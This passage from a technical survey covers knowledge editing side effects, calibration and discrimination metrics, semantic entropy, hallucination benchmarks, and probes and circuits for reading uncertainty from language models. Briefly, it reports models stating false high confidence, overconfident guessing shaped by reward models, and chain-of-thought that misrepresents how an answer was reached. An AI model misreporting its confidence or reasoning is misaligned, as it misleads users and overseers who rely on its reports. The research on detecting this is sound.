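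Ren and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated answers that stay the same after an edit. By that definition the unedited model should score 100 percent, but it scores only 15.5 percent, so their test apparently counts correct answers instead. AlphaEdit's locality of 8.0 percent after the full sequence of edits is therefore a fall of about half, not a loss of 92 percent of unrelated knowledge.

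The gap can be much wider in models that reason about images. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the written reasoning relied on the new fact. Vision-R1 scored 5.5 to 99 points lower on this test than under teacher forcing, depending on the method and the images. For a standard model, the gap was under 23 points. After edits with fine-tuning, LoRA (fine-tuning through small low-rank updates) or WISE, none of Vision-R1's outputs followed the reasoning format it had learned.

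In other cases the model rejected the edit in its reasoning because the picture contradicted it, as when an edit assigned a Mexican university library to an Oxford college. Rejecting a false claim on visual evidence is arguably good behavior, so these cases are weaker evidence against the editing methods than the broken format is.

Edits may also fail to carry over from text to images. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited facts in models that produce both, for example so that apples are blue. The editing methods got the text right in up to about 92 percent of cases, but the best overall accuracy for images was 18.5 percent. Having the model write out the edited fact before drawing improved the results for every model and editing method tested.

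### How damage accumulates

The spillover from single edits accumulates. Suppose 1,000 edits each shift the output for an unrelated key by 1 percent of the output's original length. The total shift is about 32 percent (√1000 percent) of that length if the shifts point in random directions and partly cancel, but ten times that length if they all point the same way.

Ren and colleagues argue that the same shift does more harm in some directions than in others. They measure the change along each principal direction of the activations relative to its usual size:

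R = √n · |c| / σ

Here c is the change, n is the number of sampled activations, and σ/√n is the typical activation along that direction. A shift of 0.1 hardly matters where the typical activation is 10 but is as large as the signal where the typical activation is 0.1. Larger values of R were associated with less reliable edits for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit.

In their spectral study, Zhang and colleagues looked at the weights instead. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple input-output mappings:

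W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by σ and adds the result to the output along a direction u. Random changes to the terms with the largest σ hurt Llama 3's general performance most. As the model collapsed under repeated MEMIT edits, the directions in these terms rotated until they were almost perpendicular to the originals. Repeated edits can also enlarge the weights. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the norm of one matrix had risen from 106 to about 20,900.

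The proposed remedy, REVIVE, expresses each update in terms of the original u and v and deletes every part that involves one of the strongest directions. This held the norm in GPT-J to 163. With REVIVE added, editing methods preserved an average of 86 percent of Llama 3's performance on language-understanding tasks after 10,000 edits, whereas AlphaEdit alone had collapsed after 8,000. REVIVE also made the edits more reliable, raising MEMIT's efficacy from 62.3 to 95.6 percent.

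REVIVE did much less to protect neighboring facts. On prompts about similar subjects, Llama 3 gave the correct answer the higher probability 89.7 percent of the time before editing and 62.2 percent after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE. The filter protects directions that matter for general ability, but it doesn't identify individual facts to keep, such as the one about Houston.

Some editing methods, such as MEMIT, work better when updates are collected and written together than when each is applied as it arrives. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, average success in free generation was about 9 percent. MEMIT did best when it wrote all the facts in a single batch, although no method they tried in batches reached 30 percent.

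### Weighing evidence after a thousand edits

A model that has received many edits may also change how it treats documents about facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured this in Qwen2.5 7B. Suppose the model remembers Columbus as the capital of Ohio, and a passage in the prompt says Cleveland. The measure is

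M = log P(Cleveland | question, passage) − log P(Columbus | question, passage)

If the model gives the passage's answer a probability of 0.2 and its remembered answer 0.6, M is −1.1, so the model favors its memory. In a model that uses evidence well, M should be strongly negative for some facts and strongly positive for others, depending on how well the model has learned the fact and how credible the passage is.

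Anand's dispersion ratio is the standard deviation of these margins after editing divided by the standard deviation before. If four facts have margins of −6, −2, 2 and 6 before editing and −3, −1, 1 and 3 afterward, the ratio is 0.5. The mean is zero both times, so comparing means would not reveal the change.

A smaller spread of margins isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every margin leaves their order unchanged. So Anand also ranked decisions by margin size and measured the error rate as the system acted on less certain decisions. The area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC) rises when large margins no longer go with correct decisions.

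To test whether any change of the same size would have the same effect, Anand added random low-rank noise, scaled to match the edits' updates, to the same layers. The table shows results for passages that make a false claim, after either 1,000 edits or the matching noise. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Dispersion ratio | Rise in AURC |
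|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Matched noise | 62.5% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, conservative settings | 62.8% | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 0.53 | 0.164 |

The conservative LoRA did not change the MMLU score, but its effect on AURC was about twenty times that of the noise. General damage doesn't seem to explain this, because noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37 percent raised AURC by only 0.088. The two surviving editors also had opposite effects, with LoRA making the model harder to persuade and MEMIT making it easier.

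The problem also appeared in open-ended answers. When Anand gave the models retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59.2 percent to 47.1 percent after LoRA and 45.4 percent after MEMIT. Each question came with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document, so ordinary use should be less demanding.

After 1,000 edits, three of the five pairings of model and method fell to chance on MMLU while measured edit success stayed at 1.00: AlphaEdit on Qwen, and both MEMIT and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral 7B. A broken model can still pass the edit-success test because the test only compares the probabilities of two answers. Anand estimated the editors' key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made the editors worse at preserving old facts.

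The collapse also depended on the order and batch size of the edits, which a single run would not reveal. After AlphaEdit applied the same 1,000 edits in three different orders, Qwen scored 27.5, 24.5 and 51.8 percent on MMLU. With batches of 200 edits instead of 100, it scored 57.5 percent.

### Measuring the model again

Anyone who edits a model therefore has to measure its capability and confidence again, on facts the edits never touched. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, isn't enough. In Anand's data it was 0.296 for the unedited model and 0.273 for the AlphaEdit model whose performance had fallen to chance, so the edited model looked slightly better calibrated. For the conservative LoRA it was 0.299, almost unchanged, even though the model's margins had become much worse at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones.

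A test of general ability would have caught the first problem, and a test of whether more confident decisions are still correct more often would have caught the second. Any confidence threshold chosen before the edits also needs rechecking, because the same score may now correspond to a different error rate. These tests have to be repeated as edits accumulate. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit's MMLU score on Qwen was still within half a point of the original.

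## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

In Anand's experiments, editing reduced one model to guessing but left its calibration error almost unchanged. This can happen because calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy on average. Being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones is a separate property called discrimination.

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

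P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model departs from this. Researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

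Suppose a model answers ten questions about state capitals. It gets three of five right at 0.9 confidence and three of five right at 0.6 confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, the ECE would be zero, because six of them are right. But a user couldn't tell from the scores which four are wrong.

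Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, here the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score depends on both discrimination and calibration. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
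|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five and 0.6 for five, three right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the six right answers, 0.1 for the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The last set of scores is by far the most useful, although its ECE is worse than that of the constant 0.6. The Brier score ranks it first because it combines three terms:

Brier = calibration term + a(1 − a) − resolution term

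Here *a* is overall accuracy, the calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and the resolution term measures how much accuracy differs between bins. For the last row, this gives 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.01.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a model gets three of five answers right at 0.9 confidence and four of five right at 0.5, the ECE is 0.30 with separate bins. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Small samples are another problem. A perfectly calibrated model will get three or fewer of five answers right at 0.9 confidence about 8 percent of the time, so real tests need far more than ten questions.

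### Where a confidence score comes from

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into four classes. One reads the model's activations, while the other three can work from its outputs alone.

The confidence score that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. When an answer has several tokens, researchers multiply their probabilities. If "Santa" has a probability of 0.9 and "Fe" after it has 0.95, "Santa Fe" scores 0.86. Each extra token lowers the product, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.92 here. Both scores are lower when the model splits probability among equivalent wordings of an answer.

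Entropy uses the whole distribution over next tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues divide it by its maximum, so that 0 means all the probability is on one token and 1 means an even spread over the vocabulary:

H = −(1 / ln |V|) × the sum over all tokens v of P(v) ln P(v)

Across the eight models, larger models tended to reach a lower minimum entropy, which had a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger models also tend to be more accurate, so some of their extra confidence may be justified.

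Repeated sampling estimates confidence without using token probabilities. Researchers ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If six of the ten answers are "Austin", the confidence in "Austin" is 0.6. This requires generating ten answers instead of one.

Researchers can also measure confidence by having the model evaluate its own answer, a method Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022. They put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability of "True". Because there are only two options, the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. However, the same factual error in the model can produce both a wrong answer and a high probability of "True". A model edited to place Dallas in Ohio may well rate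 "Columbus" as true when the question is which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

Finally, anyone can ask a chatbot how confident it is. The stated number is also generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the agreement between samples. Shorinwa and colleagues describe a model that was wrong about the lowest temperature recorded in Antarctica and then said it was "100% confident". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stated confidence tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express uncertainty.

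### Semantic entropy

Counting agreement is easy when the answers are single names. For sentences, researchers need to know which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Austin" and "It's Austin, Texas" pass this test. "A city in Texas" follows from "Austin" but doesn't imply it, so it goes in a separate group. Another language model usually makes these judgments.
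3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p is each group's share of the samples:

SE = −Σ p ln p

Suppose six of ten answers mean Austin, three mean Dallas and one means Houston. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Now suppose the six Austin answers used three wordings, one three times, one twice and one once. Treating each wording as a different answer would raise the entropy to about 1.50, and much of that would be uncertainty about phrasing.

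Semantic entropy can't detect consistent errors, because it measures how much answers vary in meaning, not whether they are correct. If the edited model answers "Columbus" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. The same is true of a misconception the model learned in training and repeats every time. Taking a hundred samples wouldn't help, because they would all come from the same distribution. The method is better suited to detecting made-up answers, which often vary from one attempt to the next.

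High entropy can also be harmless. A model asked to name any city in Texas might give ten different correct answers. Shorinwa and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more training could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, as with tomorrow's temperature. The seventh decimal place of √2 is an example of epistemic uncertainty because the digit is fixed. It is 5, but GPT-4o mini answered 6. Semantic entropy by itself doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

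The score is also not a probability. A value of 0.90 nats doesn't correspond to any particular rate of correct answers, so researchers can compute the score's AUROC, but they need labeled examples to convert it to a probability before they can compute its ECE.

### Adjusting the scores

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized in 2017, is a simple correction for overconfidence. It divides every logit z by a single number T before the softmax:

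P(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the options. Researchers choose the T that makes the correct answers most probable on a set of labeled questions. If the ten questions in the first example each had two options, the best T would be about 4.7, which would turn 0.9 into 0.61 and 0.6 into 0.52. The ECE would fall from 0.15 to about 0.05, but the AUROC would stay at 0.5. Accuracy wouldn't change either, because the most probable option for each question stays the same. No single T can correct a model that is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another.

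### Deciding when to answer

A calibrated score makes it possible to set a threshold below which a model should abstain. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" is worth 0. Answering with a probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake is as bad as a correct answer is good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If a mistake is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent. An overconfident model will answer when it shouldn't. For example, if it is right only 60 percent of the time when its confidence score is 0.95, it will still answer at the 90 percent threshold. The rule is also useless when the model discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers, because a model that gives 0.6 to everything will answer every question or none,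 depending on the threshold.

Conformal methods offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the scores being calibrated. In a basic version, researchers take 99 labeled questions and record the probability the model gives to each correct answer. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.2, the system returns every candidate answer to a new question with a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the model gives Austin 0.6, Dallas 0.3 and Houston 0.1, the system returns Austin and Dallas.

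The set will contain the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time, because the new question's correct answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the set includes it whenever it falls in the first 90. This relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new question could just as well have been one of the labeled ones. The guarantee holds even with bad scores, but they make the sets larger and less useful.

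The guarantee is an average over questions, so a system could meet it while being right 98 percent of the time about large states and 60 percent of the time about small ones. Open-ended text is harder to cover because nobody can list every possible answer. A set built from the model's samples will miss a correct answer that the model never produces.

### How training changes calibration

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it toward calibrated probabilities because the average loss, −log P(next token), is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, has other objectives. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites several studies from 2022 to 2025 in which pretrained models had well-calibrated next-token probabilities and post-training made the calibration significantly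 worse. *DiCal* (2026) also lists studies that found overconfidence after post-training.

One likely cause is the reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human raters during reinforcement learning. Work from 2025 found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct, and the assistant then learns to sound confident. Some researchers have tried to correct the assistant's confidence using the pretrained model, which is better calibrated. This approach needs fewer labeled answers.

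Long reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to interpret. Suppose the model reasons its way to Texas in seven out of ten attempts at the Dallas question and to Ohio in the other three, then gives its final answer a probability of 0.99 each time. Its overall probability of answering "Austin" is only about 0.7, which a single attempt wouldn't show. Measuring the overall probability requires several complete attempts, which can take a lot of computation when each one runs to thousands of tokens.

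Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that off-the-shelf reasoning models mostly state one of a few high confidence values, and that this pattern persists through reinforcement learning meant to correct it. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, so a model that reports 95 percent on every attempt never earns a reward for reporting 40 percent. The finding doesn't show that long reasoning causes overconfidence, because reasoning models also differ from other models in their training.

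### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can put confidence into the reward directly. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence q, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A reward for correctness alone is just y. A simple reward based on the Brier score is

R = y − (y − q)²

If the model has a 60 percent chance of being right, stating 0.9 earns 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27 on average, and stating 0.6 earns 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. The average reward is highest when q equals the true probability, which makes this a "proper" scoring rule. With the first reward, both statements earn 0.60 on average, so training does not correct an inflated number. Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of zero.

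Experiments on small models agree with the theory. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, including Qwen 3 (4B) and a small Gemma 4. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. On a mathematics dataset, Qwen 2.5 (3B) was well calibrated after training with either of two rewards based on the Brier score. The trend was similar across the other datasets and models, though results from models this small may not carry over to frontier models.

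Even when trained with a good reward, a model may never state low confidence. Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, addresses this by adding a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It sets a target confidence for each response based on how often the model solves the question and whether that response was correct. It then balances the training examples so that they include low, middle and high confidence values. CalibSFT lowered calibration error and improved discrimination across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning algorithms, while accuracy stayed about the same. The improvement in discrimination matters more, because temperature scaling can often reduce calibration error without retraining.

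### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models count correct answers and score a wrong answer the same as no answer. This makes c zero in the threshold above, so a model should answer however unlikely it is to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that independently tests AI models, argues that this grading encourages models and the laboratories that train them to attempt every question. It makes an exception for tasks such as writing new software features, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

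The argument describes the incentive correctly. It is harder to judge how much of today's overconfidence the incentive explains, because reward models that favor confident answers would have the same effect. Changing the penalty also changes only when a model should answer, so a model that poorly distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones would still abstain on the wrong questions.

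Artificial Analysis built its own test to penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law and health. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. This sets c to 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others.

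The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers and is meant to measure how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The table shows results from October and November 2026. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

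| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

The figures for Gemini and Opus come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which also gives a rate of 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a rate of 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55 percent. A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer to only about one question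 in eight, but it answered more than half of the questions it couldn't get right.

Developers can change the rate a great deal between models. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The rate can also change with effort within one model, as with Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a rate of 11 percent at high effort and 4 percent at medium effort. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had a rate of 8 percent, far below the strongest models.

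None of this measures calibration, because the test doesn't compare confidence scores with outcomes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states a confidence of 0.6 each time and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100 percent because it answered the other 40 questions wrongly instead of declining them. A second model declines 40 questions and answers 60 with a stated confidence of 0.99, getting 50 right. Its hallucination rate is only 20 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, but it is overconfident, since only 83 percent of its answers are correct. The test also can't distinguish a wrong guess from a firmly held misconception, because it counts both as wrong answers that the model should have withheld.

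### Labels and changing inputs

Measuring calibration requires knowing the right answers. With 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, the margin of error on the accuracy is about 6 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 2 takes roughly 900 answers. Researchers need that many for each confidence level they want to check, and again for each subject if they suspect that calibration varies between subjects. Labeling answers as right or wrong is harder for medical advice or long reports than for state capitals, because one answer may contain twenty claims of which two are wrong.

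Calibration can also disappear when the mix of questions changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, but is right on 95 percent of easy questions and 70 percent of hard ones. On a test with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, its overall accuracy is 90 percent, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If users then ask equal numbers of each, accuracy drops to 82.5 percent while confidence stays at 0.9. A temperature or threshold chosen on the test would now be wrong, and the conformal guarantee would no longer hold, because the new questions aren't exchangeable with the old ones. Detecting the change takes fresh labels, or at least a sign that the questions have changed.

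Even a reliable confidence score doesn't show why a model made an error. A model that answers the Dallas prompt with "Dallas" at a confidence of 0.4 might have failed to retrieve Texas, or it might have retrieved Texas and failed to select a capital. The score is the same in both cases, although the first failure would probably affect other questions about Dallas and the second would probably affect questions about other states' capitals.

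## Reading uncertainty from internal activations

Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers vary, but scoring one answer requires generating about ten. If the activations behind a single answer carry the same information, a small classifier could extract it with almost no extra computation. Activations might also show why the model is uncertain, which a score computed from its answers can't show. The methods range from probes, which add one dot product to a run, to error detectors that need a separate attribution graph for every line of an answer.

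### Predicting whether an answer is correct

To train a correctness probe, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers and grade its responses. They save one activation per question, usually from a middle or late layer, at the last token of either the question or the model's answer. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the activation whether the model's answer was right.

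A rough direction for correctness can be computed from few labels. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. This direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so these early figures deserve little weight. When Armstrong and colleagues instead compared correct answers with no answer at all, the resulting direction mostly reflected the presence of an answer. In three small models, it picked the correct option less often than log-probability did.

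A correctness probe may also learn something specific to its training questions. If a model is good at geography and bad at chemistry, a probe can score well by recognizing the subject, but this doesn't help when all the questions are about chemistry. Evidence on whether probes transfer to other kinds of questions is mixed. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on bare sums were about 85 percent accurate on sums inside written reasoning, nearly as accurate as probes trained on such reasoning, though both settings involve the same calculation. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular in two of three models.

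### Predicting semantic entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, changed what the probe predicts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model answer each question once, choosing the most probable tokens, and save an activation.
2. Sample ten more answers to the same question and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Find the threshold that best divides the entropies into a low and a high group. For scores of 0, 0.2, 1.7 and 1.9, it falls between 0.2 and 1.7.
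4. Train a logistic regression to predict from the activation whether the entropy is high.

Training the probes does not require correct answers, so any suitable set of questions will do. Across several older Llama, Mistral and Phi models, the probes identified high-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did only slightly worse when applied to the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had generated any text.

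Sampling for semantic entropy multiplies the compute needed to answer a question by five to ten, while the probe adds almost none. But labeling 2,000 training questions for the probe requires generating 22,000 answers. If the probe then saves ten answers per question, it makes up for the labeling after 2,200 questions.

To check that the probe tracks uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although its training data had included no such passages. But on a biomedical dataset, even probes on early layers had very high AUROCs. They suspect that these probes were recognizing yes-or-no questions, whose answers can't vary much in meaning.

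Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes detected wrong answers about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. On a dataset left out of training, the semantic entropy probes averaged 2 to 11 points higher in AUROC, depending on the model and answer length, possibly because a model's own uncertainty is easier to read from its activations than a fact about the outside world. Sampling still worked better than either kind of probe. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses semantic entropy probes to check answers based on retrieved documents, reports a loss of precision of about 10 percent.

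Like semantic entropy itself, the probes cannot flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time, even if they predict semantic entropy perfectly.

### Turning a probe's score into a probability

A logistic probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not match the error rate in use. A semantic entropy probe estimates the chance that semantic entropy is high, not the chance that the answer is wrong. A correctness probe does estimate the chance that an answer is correct, but its estimate reflects the mix of answers in its training data.

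Suppose researchers train a correctness probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the probe gives a new answer a 0.8 chance of being wrong, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one answer in ten is wrong in actual use, the odds should be divided by nine, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31.

A common correction, Platt scaling, fits two numbers to labeled questions that the probe hasn't seen:

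P(wrong) = σ(a·s + b)

Here, s is the probe's score before it passes through the sigmoid function σ. The number a makes scores more or less extreme, as temperature scaling does, and b adjusts for how common errors are. In the example, a is 1 and b is −ln 9, or about −2.2. The AUROC stays the same as long as a is positive. Researchers have to refit both numbers when the mix of questions changes.

*What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes its correctness probe as reasonably calibrated, with Brier scores from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. Those scores are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. A baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy, would score 0.16 for a model that is right 80 percent of the time and 0.12 for one that is right 86 percent of the time. The improvement with size could therefore come entirely from larger models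 answering more questions correctly.

### Features for known and unknown names

Probes show that some information about errors is present, but not what that information is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for its source with sparse autoencoders. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored every feature at the name's last token:

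separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

The reverse difference picks out features for known names. Ranking features by their lowest score across the four types of name identifies general ones. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One became active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and another on "LeBron James".

Adding the unknown-name feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and the model sometimes made up facts about people who don't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so these results are better evidence that the features can control refusal than that they normally do.

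Removal is a better test of normal use. Ferrando and colleagues changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-name direction d, a vector of length one:

W′ = W − ddᵀW

Refusals fell sharply. The features came from autoencoders trained on the model before its chat training, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing signal. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

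The features also affect recall. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the final token, and they normally attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to famous names, while adding the known-name feature increased it.

Their effect on stated confidence was much weaker. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names. The model's reports about its own knowledge may therefore depend largely on something other than the signal that controls refusal.

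### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues described a fuller version of this circuit in the same study as the Dallas graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. The model answers when features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. Haiku answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for the invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku quite consistently answered that he plays chess.

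This circuit can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues propose that the familiar name switched off the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. Similarly, a model may recognize "Dallas" without knowing who founded the city.

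### Neurons that adjust confidence

Other components change the model's confidence without representing anything about the question's subject. In 2024 Stolfo and others studied "entropy neurons" and found them in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons add long vectors to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely affect any token's logit directly. They change confidence through the final normalization, which rescales the whole residual stream vector to a standard length.

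Suppose the final vector has length 4 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 3. The total length becomes √(16 + 9) = 5, so after normalization the original part is 4/5 as large as it would have been without the neuron. All the logits shrink by the same factor, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.25. With two possible answers, a logit lead of 2.0 for "Austin" becomes 1.6, and its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.83.

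The researchers tested this by replacing the neurons' activations with their averages, first letting the normalization respond and then holding it fixed. The neurons had much less effect when the normalization was fixed. Like temperature scaling, these neurons can make a model less confident without changing its preferred answer. Their effect is already visible in the output probabilities, so reading them separately is unlikely to help much in detecting errors.

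### Attribution graphs as error detectors

An attribution graph includes far more of the computation than one activation does. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the graph's shape reveals mistakes in code written by Gemma-2-2B. They built a graph for each line of code and summarized it in numbers such as the count of active features, the density of connections and the influence of error terms. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the line was correct.

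The table compares its AUROC with the best of eight baselines, such as token probability and entropy. The last column shows the better result from training on either of the other two languages.

| Language | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | Trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The advantage within a language is large, but most of it disappears in another language. Even within a language, a threshold that caught 95 percent of the faulty lines would also flag 78 to 81 percent of the correct ones. None of the baselines was a probe trained on the same labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the graphs were necessary.

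The classifier may also be partly detecting a line's position. GPT-4o graded the code, with instructions to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong, so later lines are labeled wrong more often. The number of active features also grows with the length of the text, so it carries information about position. He and colleagues also corrected a faulty binary search by switching off one feature, but this is a single case, and they report no comparison with switching off random features.

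The paper doesn't report processing time per line, but it acknowledges that the computation may rule out real-time use. Each line needs its own graph, with up to 8,192 features, and the researchers skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduced the cost by tracing only selected tokens. Their target is different too. A written chain of reasoning is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, even if the answer is right. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works as follows:

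1. In each sentence, select tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement changes what follows.
2. Build a small attribution graph from those tokens and compress it into a vector.
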